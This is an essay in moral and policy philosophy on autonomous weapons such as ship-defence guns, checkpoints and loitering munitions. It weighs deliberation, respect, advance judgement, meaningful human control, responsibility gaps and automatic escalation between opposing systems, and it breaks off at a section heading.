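A machine might make fewer mistakes than a person who deliberates, and whether it does is a question of fact. Asaro replies that a machine that was better at telling civilians from combatants could advise a person instead of firing by itself. That is a good reply when the person has time to take advice, but not when the weapon has to fire within three seconds.

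Time to deliberate doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 2015 American forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, instead of the similarly shaped building nearby that they meant to hit, and killed about 40 civilians. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, recounts that a member of the aircrew asked beforehand whether the people outside might be civilians. The person on the ground assumed that the crew was looking at the right compound, which was the point in doubt, and answered that the Taliban held it, so the people there were hostile.

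Respect is harder to define. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a human life, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Heyns cites a comparison of such killing to exterminating "vermin". On this view, the wrong lies in how the decision to kill is made, so even an enemy soldier who could lawfully be killed by others can be wronged.

In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, finds it difficult to see why being killed by an autonomous weapon has any less dignity than being killed by a person, since people often kill out of fatigue, anger or prejudice. They do, but soldiers may still owe their enemies respect even if they often fail to show it.

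Artillery seems to me a more serious problem for the argument from respect.

A gun crew that shells a position ten kilometres away never considers the individuals there, and few people think this alone makes shelling wrong. If respect required thought about each person, it would rule out much of ordinary warfare. It might instead require only that somebody consider who could be there and whether killing them is necessary, which people could do before they switch a weapon on.

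When someone is responsible for a decision, others can demand reasons, blame or punish that person, and expect them to act differently next time. Heyns hopes that this also restrains war. He points out that the people who had taken the central military decisions in the world wars went on to found the United Nations. But they were leaders, and few of them had fired the weapons themselves. His example supports holding leaders responsible, and an automatic gun does not replace them.

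*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint wears away. This is plausible for a force that hunts people every day, but much less so for a crew whose gun occasionally destroys a rocket.

### Soldiers under fire

Soldiers often don't deliberate either, for example when they return fire as drilled or storm a room. If killing without deliberation were always wrong, armies could not allow this. But if it is acceptable from a frightened young soldier, lack of deliberation alone can hardly be enough to condemn a machine.

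Asaro anticipates this objection and answers that people make allowances for soldiers under duress, but that these allowances are not the standard to aim for. He adds that it is irresponsible to design a system that makes hurried decisions more likely. His argument is convincing when an army sets the pace itself, for example by having analysts approve a long list of targets, but less so for a ship's crew, who didn't choose the speed of the missile.

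A fast decision can still be a skilled one. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein describe a study of how fire crew commanders decide under time pressure. The commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. More than a decade of experience let them recognise what kind of fire they faced, and a plausible action came to mind. They imagined carrying it out, and if they saw a problem, they changed the plan or considered the next one that occurred to them.

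People with this kind of skill often can't say what they are responding to. Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in newborn intensive care units who could tell when a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Detailed interviews revealed a set of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

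Skilled intuition develops only when a situation contains reliable cues and the person has enough practice to learn them. Confidence is a poor guide to whether people are right. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

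Air defence meets these conditions only in part, because operators rarely see a real attack or a mislabelled jet. Checkpoint guards have a similar problem, because almost every driver is harmless and attackers change their methods. In both jobs, quick judgement probably deserves less trust than a fire commander's, unless training covers the cases that people rarely meet at work.

Training can help a good deal. Martaindale randomly assigned 87 people to a control group or to 20 minutes of training in where to look when deciding whether to shoot a suspect. The trained group made a third as many wrong decisions and was about 16 per cent faster at finding the object in the suspect's hand and telling whether it was a gun.

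### Acting for a reason without deliberating

A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has no time to deliberate, but she still brakes because of the child. Philosophers disagree about whether she acts for a reason in the full sense.

The main argument that people can act intelligently without thinking first goes back to Gilbert Ryle in 1949. Thinking is itself an act that people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of thinking before it, that act of thinking would need another, and nobody could ever begin.

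The same regress arises for reasons. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons, for instance because a choice is difficult and important. If they could act for a reason only after deliberating, they would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. At some point a person has to respond to a reason without deliberating first. If people can do this when they start to deliberate, they can also do it while driving. Deliberation is then valuable in difficult cases, but people can act for reasons without it.

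Christine Korsgaard sets a stricter condition. According to an abstract on the University of Pennsylvania's philosophy site, she holds that a person acts for a reason only if they recognise something as a reason and this recognition moves them to act. Philosophers look for such a condition partly to explain how people can be answerable for what they do. Korsgaard's condition seems to produce a regress of its own, which she has tried to avoid. Even if she is right, the driver may well pass her test, since recognising a reason need not take long. The computer on a ship's gun fails the test because it only compares range, course and speed with set limits.

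Deliberation therefore can't be the whole difference between a soldier's split-second shot and a weapon's automatic one. Defenders of human judgement need to show that a person who reacts quickly still contributes something the machine does not.

### What a quick reaction can still notice

A person may notice a reason not to fire that nobody foresaw, even without looking for one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) discusses the "naked soldier", an enemy whom the law allows a sniper to shoot but who happens to be bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Some soldiers with such a man in their sights have found that they did not want to fire. A targeting system could correctly identify him as an enemy combatant and miss everything that made them hesitate, though Wood and Rebera don't claim that shooting him would be wrong.

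Wood and Rebera argue that no set of rules can capture this sensitivity, since otherwise engineers could, and probably would, have programmed it. That argument is weak, because learned classifiers already pick up patterns that no engineer could write down. A simpler reason to expect a targeting system to miss such cases is that, if its only possible outputs are "enemy" and "not enemy", even a perfectly accurate system cannot output "enemy, but do not attack".

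People's quick judgement also fails, sometimes terribly. Kovite describes how American soldiers in Afghanistan in 2011 saw what looked like a group of men building a fighting position, at least one with a weapon across his back. The commander authorised an air attack in self-defence. The group turned out to be girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers had come under attack in the area every day for a week, and Kovite thinks this made them see danger.

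In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a similar mistake of his own. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat. He argues that AI computes probabilities but does not judge, and that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

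His story is weak evidence that people make fewer mistakes, and he accepts that software flagging contradictions in the reports might have helped. It is much better evidence for the value of having someone who takes responsibility for the decision. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) quotes a definition of moral agency as the capacity to judge right and wrong in context "while retaining responsibility for the actions and choices pursued".

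Kovite doubts that people can explain their own decisions well. In one experiment she cites, people looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive. The researcher sometimes then showed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Only a quarter of those people noticed the switch, and the rest readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as false. He gave sensible reasons, such as that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but he also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and she suspects that the feeling decided the matter.

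If she is right, investigators should be wary of soldiers' explanations of why they fired, and a machine's records could be more useful for preventing the next mistake. But Ramos could take responsibility without knowing exactly what went on in his mind. He could acknowledge the order as his, say whether he still thought it justified, apologise to the wounded and accept a punishment. A gun can't do any of these things, even if its log can show which condition triggered the shot.

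### Shooting second

Some roboticists argue that machines could spare more lives because they have no fear of dying. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to survive. Heyns acknowledges that a robot could move closer to find out and shoot only if the stranger shot first, so robots "can shoot second". In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and contrasts it with shooting first and asking questions later. A commander could sacrifice the robot, so it could protect civilians by taking risks that soldiers find hard to take.

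Tactical Science's *The Anxiety Bias* summarises a 2012 study by Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, which found that police officers were more inclined to shoot when anxious. Arkin also hopes that machines could avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Researchers have blamed scenario fulfilment for the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988.

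The argument for waiting depends on how much harm an attack would do. In the earlier ship example, the threshold for firing was F / (F + M), where F is the harm of shooting someone harmless and M is the harm of letting an attack through. If one person approaches a robot that stands alone, and a commander values the robot at a hundredth of a human life, the threshold is 1 / 1.01, or 99 per cent, so the robot should almost always wait. If an attack would also kill four soldiers behind the robot, the threshold for the same robot with the same sensors falls to about 1 / 5, or 20 per cent.

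Arkin's argument therefore supports machines that wait. It can't justify a gun that fires at once to protect itself, because losing the gun matters so little. Reflex fire makes sense only when there are people to protect, such as the 300 sailors on a ship, and then the machine can't wait safely, even though it has no fear, because the delay would endanger them. All that remains of Arkin's case is that the gun will not panic and will apply the same limits in the tenth minute of an attack as in the first, which is an advantage only while those limits are still suitable.

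A robot also doesn't need to be autonomous to reduce the effects of fear on decisions in combat. Asaro points out that a person who controls a robot from a safe place escapes much of the fear and stress of combat and can still decide whether it should fire. For a robot on patrol, remote control would keep most of the benefit that Arkin wants, provided that the radio link works and a short delay does no harm.

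A machine that waits for the other side to fire has better evidence to act on, since a shot is a better sign of someone's intentions than their appearance or path. Heyns thinks that a weapon that only returns fire might meet the legal requirements on a traditional battlefield. But it would still be responding by reflex, triggered by incoming fire, and could hit the wrong people. If such a robot had been beside the Rangers whom Ramos's platoon hit, it might have fired back at his men.

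Arkin describes his own work as baby steps, tested only in simulation, and expects machines to outperform soldiers first in narrow situations. He also supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

### A missile and a person at a checkpoint

If an object flying towards a ship really is an unmanned missile, there is nobody on board to respect, and it can't surrender or turn out to have an innocent purpose. Heyns's objection to giving machines "life and death powers over humans" therefore doesn't apply to the shot itself. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, likewise finds the ethical concerns most acute when autonomous weapons target people directly. It sees this as a key reason why armed forces have generally used such weapons only against objects such as projectiles, vehicles and aircraft. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy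 in weapons systems* would similarly allow full autonomy for some defences against objects but curb it for lethal weapons.

Commanders may even have a reason to leave missile defence to a machine. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They imagine a commander watching an adversary mobilise its forces before any attack. She can handle the current threats, but would start to make poor decisions if the enemy opened another front. She might let a machine take over the whole process of finding and destroying incoming missiles and drones, and keep her attention for decisions that need it more. They recommend this only if neither other officers nor simpler, predictable systems could relieve her.

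The remaining risk is a mistake. The computer on a Patriot battery labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile, so permission to fire automatically at missiles would have covered firing at it. If the object is an airliner, everything Heyns and Human Rights Watch say about respect applies to its passengers. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them. But the skies over Kuwait in 2003 and the Red Sea in 2024 were full of returning jets, so defenders need to know how crowded the airspace is before they rely on automatic fire.

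Deliberation would help with such mistakes only if the operator had time to check the label, and two seconds per missile is too short for that. A trained operator's quick reaction adds little, because the screen shows an icon and leaves out most of what an expert might recognise. Someone still has to answer for a mistaken shot. An operator who had no chance to stop it can hardly be held responsible, so the responsibility falls on those who chose the automatic mode and its limits.

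Suppose guards at a military checkpoint notice at 100 metres that someone approaching isn't stopping, and have to act before the person is within 30 metres. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover those 70 metres, and a car at 15 metres per second takes less than 5. Concrete blocks that force the car down to 5 metres per second would give the guards 14 seconds. The distances are invented, and a large car bomb would be dangerous from much further away. But guards usually have time for the moment of deliberation that Heyns asks for when the person is on foot, and an army that places its barriers well can often create time for it when the person is driving.

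The guards also have more to notice than a radar operator does. A driver may fail to stop because the brakes have failed, because he didn't see the sign, or because he is taking someone to hospital. An automatic gun that fired at anything that kept coming would fire on all three drivers. A guard might notice a frightened face or a passenger in labour, even in a few seconds and without being told to look. But fear may also make the guard see a weapon that isn't there, so people may not always make fewer mistakes here.

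Arkin's argument supports using a robot at a checkpoint, but it does not support the automatic gun. The robot could go out to meet the car, question the driver and risk being blown up while the soldiers stayed behind cover. This would give them more time and better information, and a person could still decide whether to shoot.

Respect matters at the checkpoint even if the person is an attacker. He might lose his nerve, be wounded or put up his hands, and a guard could then let him live. Heyns fears that machines built to meet only the minimum standards for soldiers would lack the human capacity to exceed those standards and show compassion. He also calls the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018). Checkpoint guards often do something close to police work, since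 most people they stop are ordinary travellers.

If the guard shoots a harmless driver, the driver's family can ask why, and someone can explain why the guard shot him in particular. If the weapon fired automatically, a commander could explain only why the army had chosen the rule and that the car had met its conditions. The commander could still take responsibility for the rule, but nobody would have decided that this particular man should die.

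Many targets fall between these two cases, because a target classed as an object may have people inside it. The Phalanx on a ship can engage fast attack boats, which usually have a crew. The crew can surrender, and they may be smugglers or fishermen who have come too close. A boat travelling at 20 metres per second takes about two minutes to get from 3 kilometres away to 500 metres, which is long enough for someone on the ship to hail it, fire a warning shot and decide whether to fire at it. The speed of missiles does not justify firing automatically at boats, even when the same gun defends against both.

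## Whether judgement made in advance is enough

By the time a missile is close enough for a ship's gun to fire at it, most of the people who could have prevented a mistake have finished their work. They have chosen what triggers the gun, which types of target it may fire at, and the area, hours and mode in which it operates, and somebody has switched it on. *Advance judgement* covers all these decisions about where, when and against what a system may fire. Heyns and Asaro want a person to deliberate before a weapon kills. Whether advance judgement can meet that demand depends on how well people can foresee the situation in which the gun will be used.

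### From the design office to the shot

In 2019 Australia described its controls on autonomous weapons as a series of stages, which Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, summarises. They begin with law, policy and design, continue through testing, training and strategic guidance, and end with the decisions to deploy a force and to use a particular weapon. For an imaginary frigate with a gun like the Phalanx, the stages might look like this:

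| Time before the shot | Who | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Engineers and naval planners | Which readings set off the gun, and which limits a crew can change |
| Months or years | Testers and military lawyers | Whether the gun is reliable enough and its intended use lawful |
| Weeks | Government and fleet headquarters | Whether to send the ship, what threats to expect, when it may fire |
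| Hours | The captain | Speed limits, mode, and directions in which the gun may not fire |
| Minutes | The captain or the officer on watch | Whether to switch to automatic now |
| Seconds | An operator, if there is time | Whether to stop the shot |

Suppose headquarters expects missiles flying at 300 metres per second. As in the earlier example, the captain sets the gun's lower speed limit at 280 to exclude most airliners. Before entering a strait, she checks the radar picture, confirms that the ship's helicopter is on deck and orders automatic mode. Forty minutes later, a track heads for the ship at 290 metres per second. The track meets every condition for firing and nobody stops the shot, so the gun fires.

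If the track was a missile, the captain's judgement was sound and the gun carried it out. If it was a friendly jet coming home, several people contributed to the mistake. The captain chose a limit that included the jet, headquarters didn't warn her about returning aircraft, and the engineers built a gun that doesn't use radio replies from friendly aircraft.

Earlier decisions also restrict later ones. The captain can't set the gun to spare climbing aircraft if the engineers gave her no setting for altitude. She could see the strait, but her only settings came from engineers who had years to think and knew nothing about it. Devitt therefore wants commanders to take part in a weapon's development, so that they can influence its limits and safeguards.

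### The case for counting it as control

Horowitz and Scharre think people control automatic defences through the rules of engagement, the decision to activate the system, and supervision by someone who can turn it off when it no longer suits the circumstances. Under their general standard for meaningful human control, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, but they need not approve each shot. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use is lawful. The weapon must also be tested and its operators trained so that they can control it effectively.

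In one thought experiment, a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot without judging anything. A person's presence at the moment of firing is therefore not enough for control, and a captain who studied the local air traffic the night before may understand a shot better than the operator who presses the button.

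Horowitz and Scharre add that nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling, and that since the catapult was invented people have attacked places they could not see in real time. The comparison is limited, because a stone flies for seconds towards something the slinger picked out, while an automatic gun may stay ready for weeks and fire at whatever meets its conditions. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets.

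Their method also favours their conclusion. They hold that no practical definition of meaningful control can rule out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and they count automatic defences among these. Because the definition has to allow these defences, it can't be evidence that people control them well enough.

Devitt sets out what good advance judgement would require and proposes an *advance control directive*. It is modelled on the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding, in case they later become unable to decide. These directives let a patient make a valid decision long before others act on it, even when the result may be death. Devitt also points out that someone who plants a garden still feels responsible for the harvest six months later.

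A commander would sign the directive before deploying the weapon. Devitt lists nine things it should contain, including the weapon's vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions and settings the commander authorises, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. The directive would also distinguish what the manufacturer designed from what the commander authorised, and specify what the weapon must record for later review.

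People would exercise most of their judgement while preparing the weapon. Commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would run it through many simulated scenarios, slowed down so that they could think through decisions the real weapon makes too fast to follow. They would then set its triggers based on what they saw. As with a patient's consent, signed approval would count for little if somebody had withheld important facts from the person signing.

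Advance care directives have helped some patients, but Devitt acknowledges that a large body of research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what actually happens. She argues that planning may be good enough for machines, because engineers can limit them to a few functions.

That is plausible for a gun with three conditions, but the comparison with medicine has another weakness. A doctor or relative reads the patient's directive at the bedside, and may realise that someone who refused a ventilator five years ago was thinking of a different illness. Nobody rereads the captain's directive between detection and firing. Devitt notes that the machine cannot depart from the agreement, which makes it dependable but also means it will carry out instructions that no longer make sense.

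More recently, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) proposed moving people from execution to command. Their chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*, has the same main title as Devitt's and builds on *mission command*, a doctrine that many Western armed forces say they follow. Under it, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how. Devitt's directive sets out actions that the machine may take, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to interpret the commander's intent and choose its own actions within it.

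They illustrate this with an invented rescue. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to hospital by a partly hidden route, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the purpose of the order was to save the soldier, and the commander approves once contact returns.

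Most people would want a human driver to do the same. The example is less reassuring for a weapon, because the vehicle relaxed a limit just when it couldn't contact anyone. A captain who forbids her gun to fire into an air corridor wants it to hold fire there even when she is out of contact. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines, and that machines can use a commander's intent only in some contexts. A reflex weapon can't use it at all, so the captain's intent affects the gun only if she can express it as a setting.

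### What the earlier judgement leaves out

When the captain set her limit at 280 metres per second, she judged that nearly everything approaching faster than that, in this strait on this night, would be a missile. She may have been right about that and still have killed the crew of a returning jet, because she was judging a type of situation and nobody, including her, considered that particular jet.

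Whether judgement made in advance is enough depends on its purpose. Thinking beforehand about the people who might be there may be enough to respect them, as it may be when firing artillery. Preventing mistakes in advance is harder, because the exceptions that matter are often ones nobody thought of when choosing the settings.

Circumstances can also change after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, discuss the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars it detects. At launch, the commander may know the radars are in open country. Hours later, the enemy may have driven one close to a school or a hospital. The Harpy would still attack it, because it is the type of target the commander approved. A similar problem arises with a ship's gun when a raid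 ends and most of the aircraft around it are friendly again.

Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's position that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. They accept that this may be enough for a fixed target in a known location. But a state has a duty of care towards civilians, and it cannot carry out that duty if civilians unexpectedly appear and nobody can influence the weapon after launch.

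In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz is more pessimistic still. She doubts that people can keep enough control over AI-enabled weapons to act as moral agents, partly because they lack time and knowledge. To show how little time they have, she cites the Phalanx and the SeaRAM missile launcher, which complete their task within a few seconds. She also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that, with a machine faster than ourselves, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off".

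Judging in advance partly answers Wiener's worry about human slowness, since a captain who can't assess a missile in two seconds may still have time to assess the strait the night before. But Wiener was writing about switching the machine off, and even a captain who had excellent reasons for activating the gun needs something to make her reconsider. If the gun hasn't fired for hours, she may not notice that the traffic around the ship has changed.

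The lack of knowledge is harder to make up for by planning. Schwarz argues that people can take moral responsibility for an action only if they have a reasonable idea of its foreseeable results. Nobody can read a learned classifier the way a captain can read the Phalanx's three conditions. Schwarz describes a neural network that learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An officer who authorised a weapon to respond to the network's "wolf" label would have authorised it to respond to snow. A week of deliberation would not have revealed this unless somebody had tested the network on a wolf standing on grass. Frequent software updates add to the problem, because the officer may understand only an earlier version.

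### Ten minutes and a month

A captain who expects an attack in open sea might switch a gun to automatic for ten minutes. She might also leave the same gun, with the same settings, on automatic for a month near a busy air corridor.

An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 150 km in ten minutes. If the captain sees no aircraft within 150 km when she switches the gun on, no airliner can reach the ship during the ten minutes before she switches it off. By the earlier horizon formula, a radar 20 metres above the sea can cover that distance for anything flying higher than about a kilometre. Low-flying aircraft, fast jets and anything that takes off nearby could still surprise her. Apart from these, she has considered every particular aircraft the gun could fire at, so judging the type of situation is almost the same as judging the case.

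When the captain gives the order, most of the aircraft that will pass the ship in the third week are still far away, so she can only estimate how many there will be and how often the gun will mistake one for a missile.

Suppose that one harmless aircraft an hour comes within the gun's reach in open sea, and ten an hour near the corridor. Suppose also that the gun fires at one in 20,000 of them, about Patriot's rate in 2003, and that nobody stops it.

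| | Ten minutes, open sea | One hour, near the corridor | One month, near the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless aircraft within reach, on average | 0.17 | 10 | 7,200 |
| Chance of at least one mistaken shot | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 30% |

The crowded airspace multiplies the expected number of mistakes by 10, and the longer activation multiplies it by 4,320. In this example, how long the captain chooses to leave the gun on matters far more than where she chooses to use it.

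Requiring her to renew the order every hour would reduce the risk only if she looked at the traffic each time and sometimes kept the gun off. Otherwise, a risk of 1 in 2,000 each hour would again add up to about 30 per cent over the 720 hours in a month. She could also set the gun not to fire towards the corridor, but an attacker who learned of this could send missiles from that direction.

Leaving the gun on for the month could still be right in a bad enough war. If each aircraft carries 100 people and the captain would switch the gun off after one mistake, leaving it on for the month would kill 30 people on average. That would be justified if there were more than a 10 per cent chance that the automatic gun would stop a missile that would otherwise kill all 300 of the crew. For the ten minutes in open sea, a chance of about 1 in 360,000 would be enough. A captain who makes this comparison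 has exercised real judgement about the total number of deaths to expect over the month, but not about any particular aircraft.

### Matching control to the setting

A single rule for all automatic weapons would treat these two activations alike. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose a graded model based on Sharkey's five levels of control. By default, a person must choose the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions, which corresponds to levels 1 and 2. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Each exception would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. In their later article, they give an example of such a rule, which in simpler words is:

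```
if    the weapon only defends, and only against objects
and   its surroundings are structured enough
then  a person must supervise it and be able to override it
```

This is level 4. Sharkey rejects it altogether, but Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it for the Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German Mantis gun when these protect people from incoming shells and missiles. There would be more reason for stricter control if civilians were nearby, or if the weapon learned, circled for hours or worked in a swarm.

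The levels are meant to preserve three things that Amoroso and Tamburrini want from human control. A person should be able to catch the weapon's failures, someone should be accountable for unlawful attacks, and a moral agent should make the decisions that affect people's lives.

They rule out level 5, at which nobody intervenes after activation, except that it may be acceptable when the area and the time are so limited that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human. They compare two uses of guided missiles. An officer who picks out a line of enemy tanks and fires several missiles that divide the tanks among themselves has chosen the targets. But if a Brimstone, a British missile, searches a designated area for something to hit, the missile seems to have chosen the target. An early version of the Brimstone worked only in this second way. The Royal Air Force found that this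 was incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

The model is weakest in its treatment of guns such as the Phalanx. Level 4 requires a supervisor who can stop the shot, which no one can do with two seconds per missile. During a saturation attack, the gun is therefore at level 5 in practice, regardless of the procedures in its manual. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly concede this in a note to the earlier report, where they suggest that defences needing a split-second response may require a special regime. Their exception for tightly limited activations may already provide one. It could well cover ten minutes in an empty sea, though not a month near an air corridor. For the fastest attacks, limits on area and time would then have to provide most of the protection that the model assigns to a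 supervisor.

### Who answers for a mistaken shot

After a gun shoots down a harmless aircraft, investigators can ask who chose the gun's limits, who switched it on and who left it on. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the attacks of artificially intelligent weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the designers, who built the machine to choose without them, or the commander, whose order did not determine what it attacked, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

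This *responsibility gap* is hard to find in a gun that follows written rules, such as the Phalanx, which makes no choice of its own between the captain's order and the shot. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the case for a gap fails even for more advanced machines, because it relies on an incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but cannot be responsible for them. If the machine only carries out what people have designed and ordered, those people remain responsible. Sparrow (2016) himself grants in *Robots and respect* that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings.

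Himmelreich (2019) replies to the argument that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote his definition, by which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without that order. The frigate's captain seems to meet this definition, because the gun fires at any track that satisfies the conditions when it is on and never fires when it is off. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that she must also be confident that the real situation resembles the one she had in mind, which is difficult when the surroundings are crowded or change quickly.

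Yet not knowing which aircraft the gun will hit doesn't always excuse the captain. A captain who leaves it on for a month can work out that it has about a 30 per cent chance of hitting one. If she takes that risk without good reason and the gun hits an aircraft, she deserves blame. A captain who checked the sky and switched the gun on for ten minutes deserves little or no blame if the 1-in-120,000 accident occurs. Blame is therefore easier to assign in the month-long case, where advance judgement protects people less.

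This assumes that she knew the error rate. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information may not be morally responsible, and in that case the blame should move to whoever failed to measure the rate or pass it on. Before the Patriot accidents of 2003, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode, so the Army could hardly say that nobody had foreseen the danger. With a learned classifier, anyone involved may not have known the error rate in the conditions of the day, and it may be that no reasonable test would have revealed it. Sparrow's argument is strongest in such a case, but one can still blame a commander for using a weapon whose errors nobody could estimate. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the philosopher Susanne Burri similarly holds that conscientious commanders use such weapons only where they can identify conditions that make killing permissible.

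Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that nobody could be criminally punished for an unlawful attack, because nobody would have had the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. They reject state compensation as a substitute because it doesn't condemn the person who did wrong, which is a fair objection. But someone who personally shoots down an airliner in the honest belief that it is a missile usually lacks the required intent too, so automatic weapons did not create this problem.

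Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, proposes relying on the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people of different ranks. Hepworth and colleagues similarly insist that a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. It may still be unclear how much blame each person in that chain deserves. After the frigate's mistake, the engineers could blame the captain's settings, the captain could blame the forecast from headquarters, and headquarters could blame the engineers' design.

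The blame may then fall on whoever last touched the controls. Devitt calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little power over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The tactical director whom an Army board recommended for a reprimand after Patriot hit the F/A-18 may be an example. A senior officer could instead agree beforehand to answer for everything the gun does. The families could then demand an explanation from that officer, even after a pure accident, but it would be unjust to punish the officer for something that no reasonable care could have prevented.

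A written directive would make it harder to shift the blame, because it would record who had accepted which risks before the ship sailed. The frigate's captain would have signed to accept a lower limit of 280 metres per second, and investigators could check what headquarters had told her about returning jets before she signed.

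## When automatic systems react to each other

A captain can authorize what her own gun may do, but she usually doesn't know how the other side has set its weapons. If those are automatic too, a shot from her gun may trigger them. Their fire may then trigger another of her weapons, so an error can escalate before anyone has checked it.

The danger of automatic systems repeatedly triggering each other comes mainly from weapons that fire back at whoever seems to have fired. Two ships whose guns fire only at incoming missiles are unlikely to do this, because shooting down a missile threatens nobody on the other ship. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that some advanced automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire, which makes defence harder to distinguish from attack.

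### Two patrols in a strait

Suppose countries A and B each keep a patrol of small armed boats in a disputed strait, 2 km apart. Both have set their guns to return fire automatically at any boat that appears to have fired. Shells take 2.5 seconds to cross the gap. The times are invented:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Sunlight flashes off a window on one of B's boats, and A's sensor classes it as gunfire |
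| 1 s | A's gun fires at the boat |
| 2 s | B's sensor detects the flash of A's gun, and B's gun fires back |
| 3.5 s | A's shells hit B's boat |
| 4.5 s | B's shells hit A's boat |
| 5 s | The other boats in both patrols detect the gunfire and join in |
| 10 s | Officers on both sides have found the right screen |
| 20 s | They understand that they are in a battle |

Only the first reading was false. After that, every gun responded correctly to real gunfire, so a better classifier on B's boats would have made no difference. If an officer had had time to check B's first shot, they would probably have approved it. Each side's records show the other firing first. Someone with both sets of records might need only an afternoon to trace the false reading to a flash of sunlight, but neither government is likely to see the other's records during the crisis.

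Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how many further shots each shot provokes on average. If that number is g, one mistaken shot leads to this many shots in all:

```
1 + g + g² + g³ + ...  =  1 / (1 − g),   if g is less than 1
```

With g at 0.5 the total is 2 shots, and at 0.9 it is 10. Above 1, the exchange tends to grow until somebody intervenes or the ammunition runs out. Suppose g is 1.2 and each round of replies takes one second, as in the table. After 20 seconds, the latest round alone would contain about 38 shots. If an officer took 20 seconds to approve each reply, only one round of replies would have happened by then, with 1.2 shots on average.

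An article from NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, distinguishes two ways this can begin. *Accidental escalation* starts with an event nobody intended, such as A's shot at the sunlight. In *inadvertent escalation*, someone acts on purpose without realising that the other side will see it as a step towards war. For example, A's government might switch its guns to automatic to show firmness, and B might take this as preparation for an attack.

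### The stock market crash of May 2010

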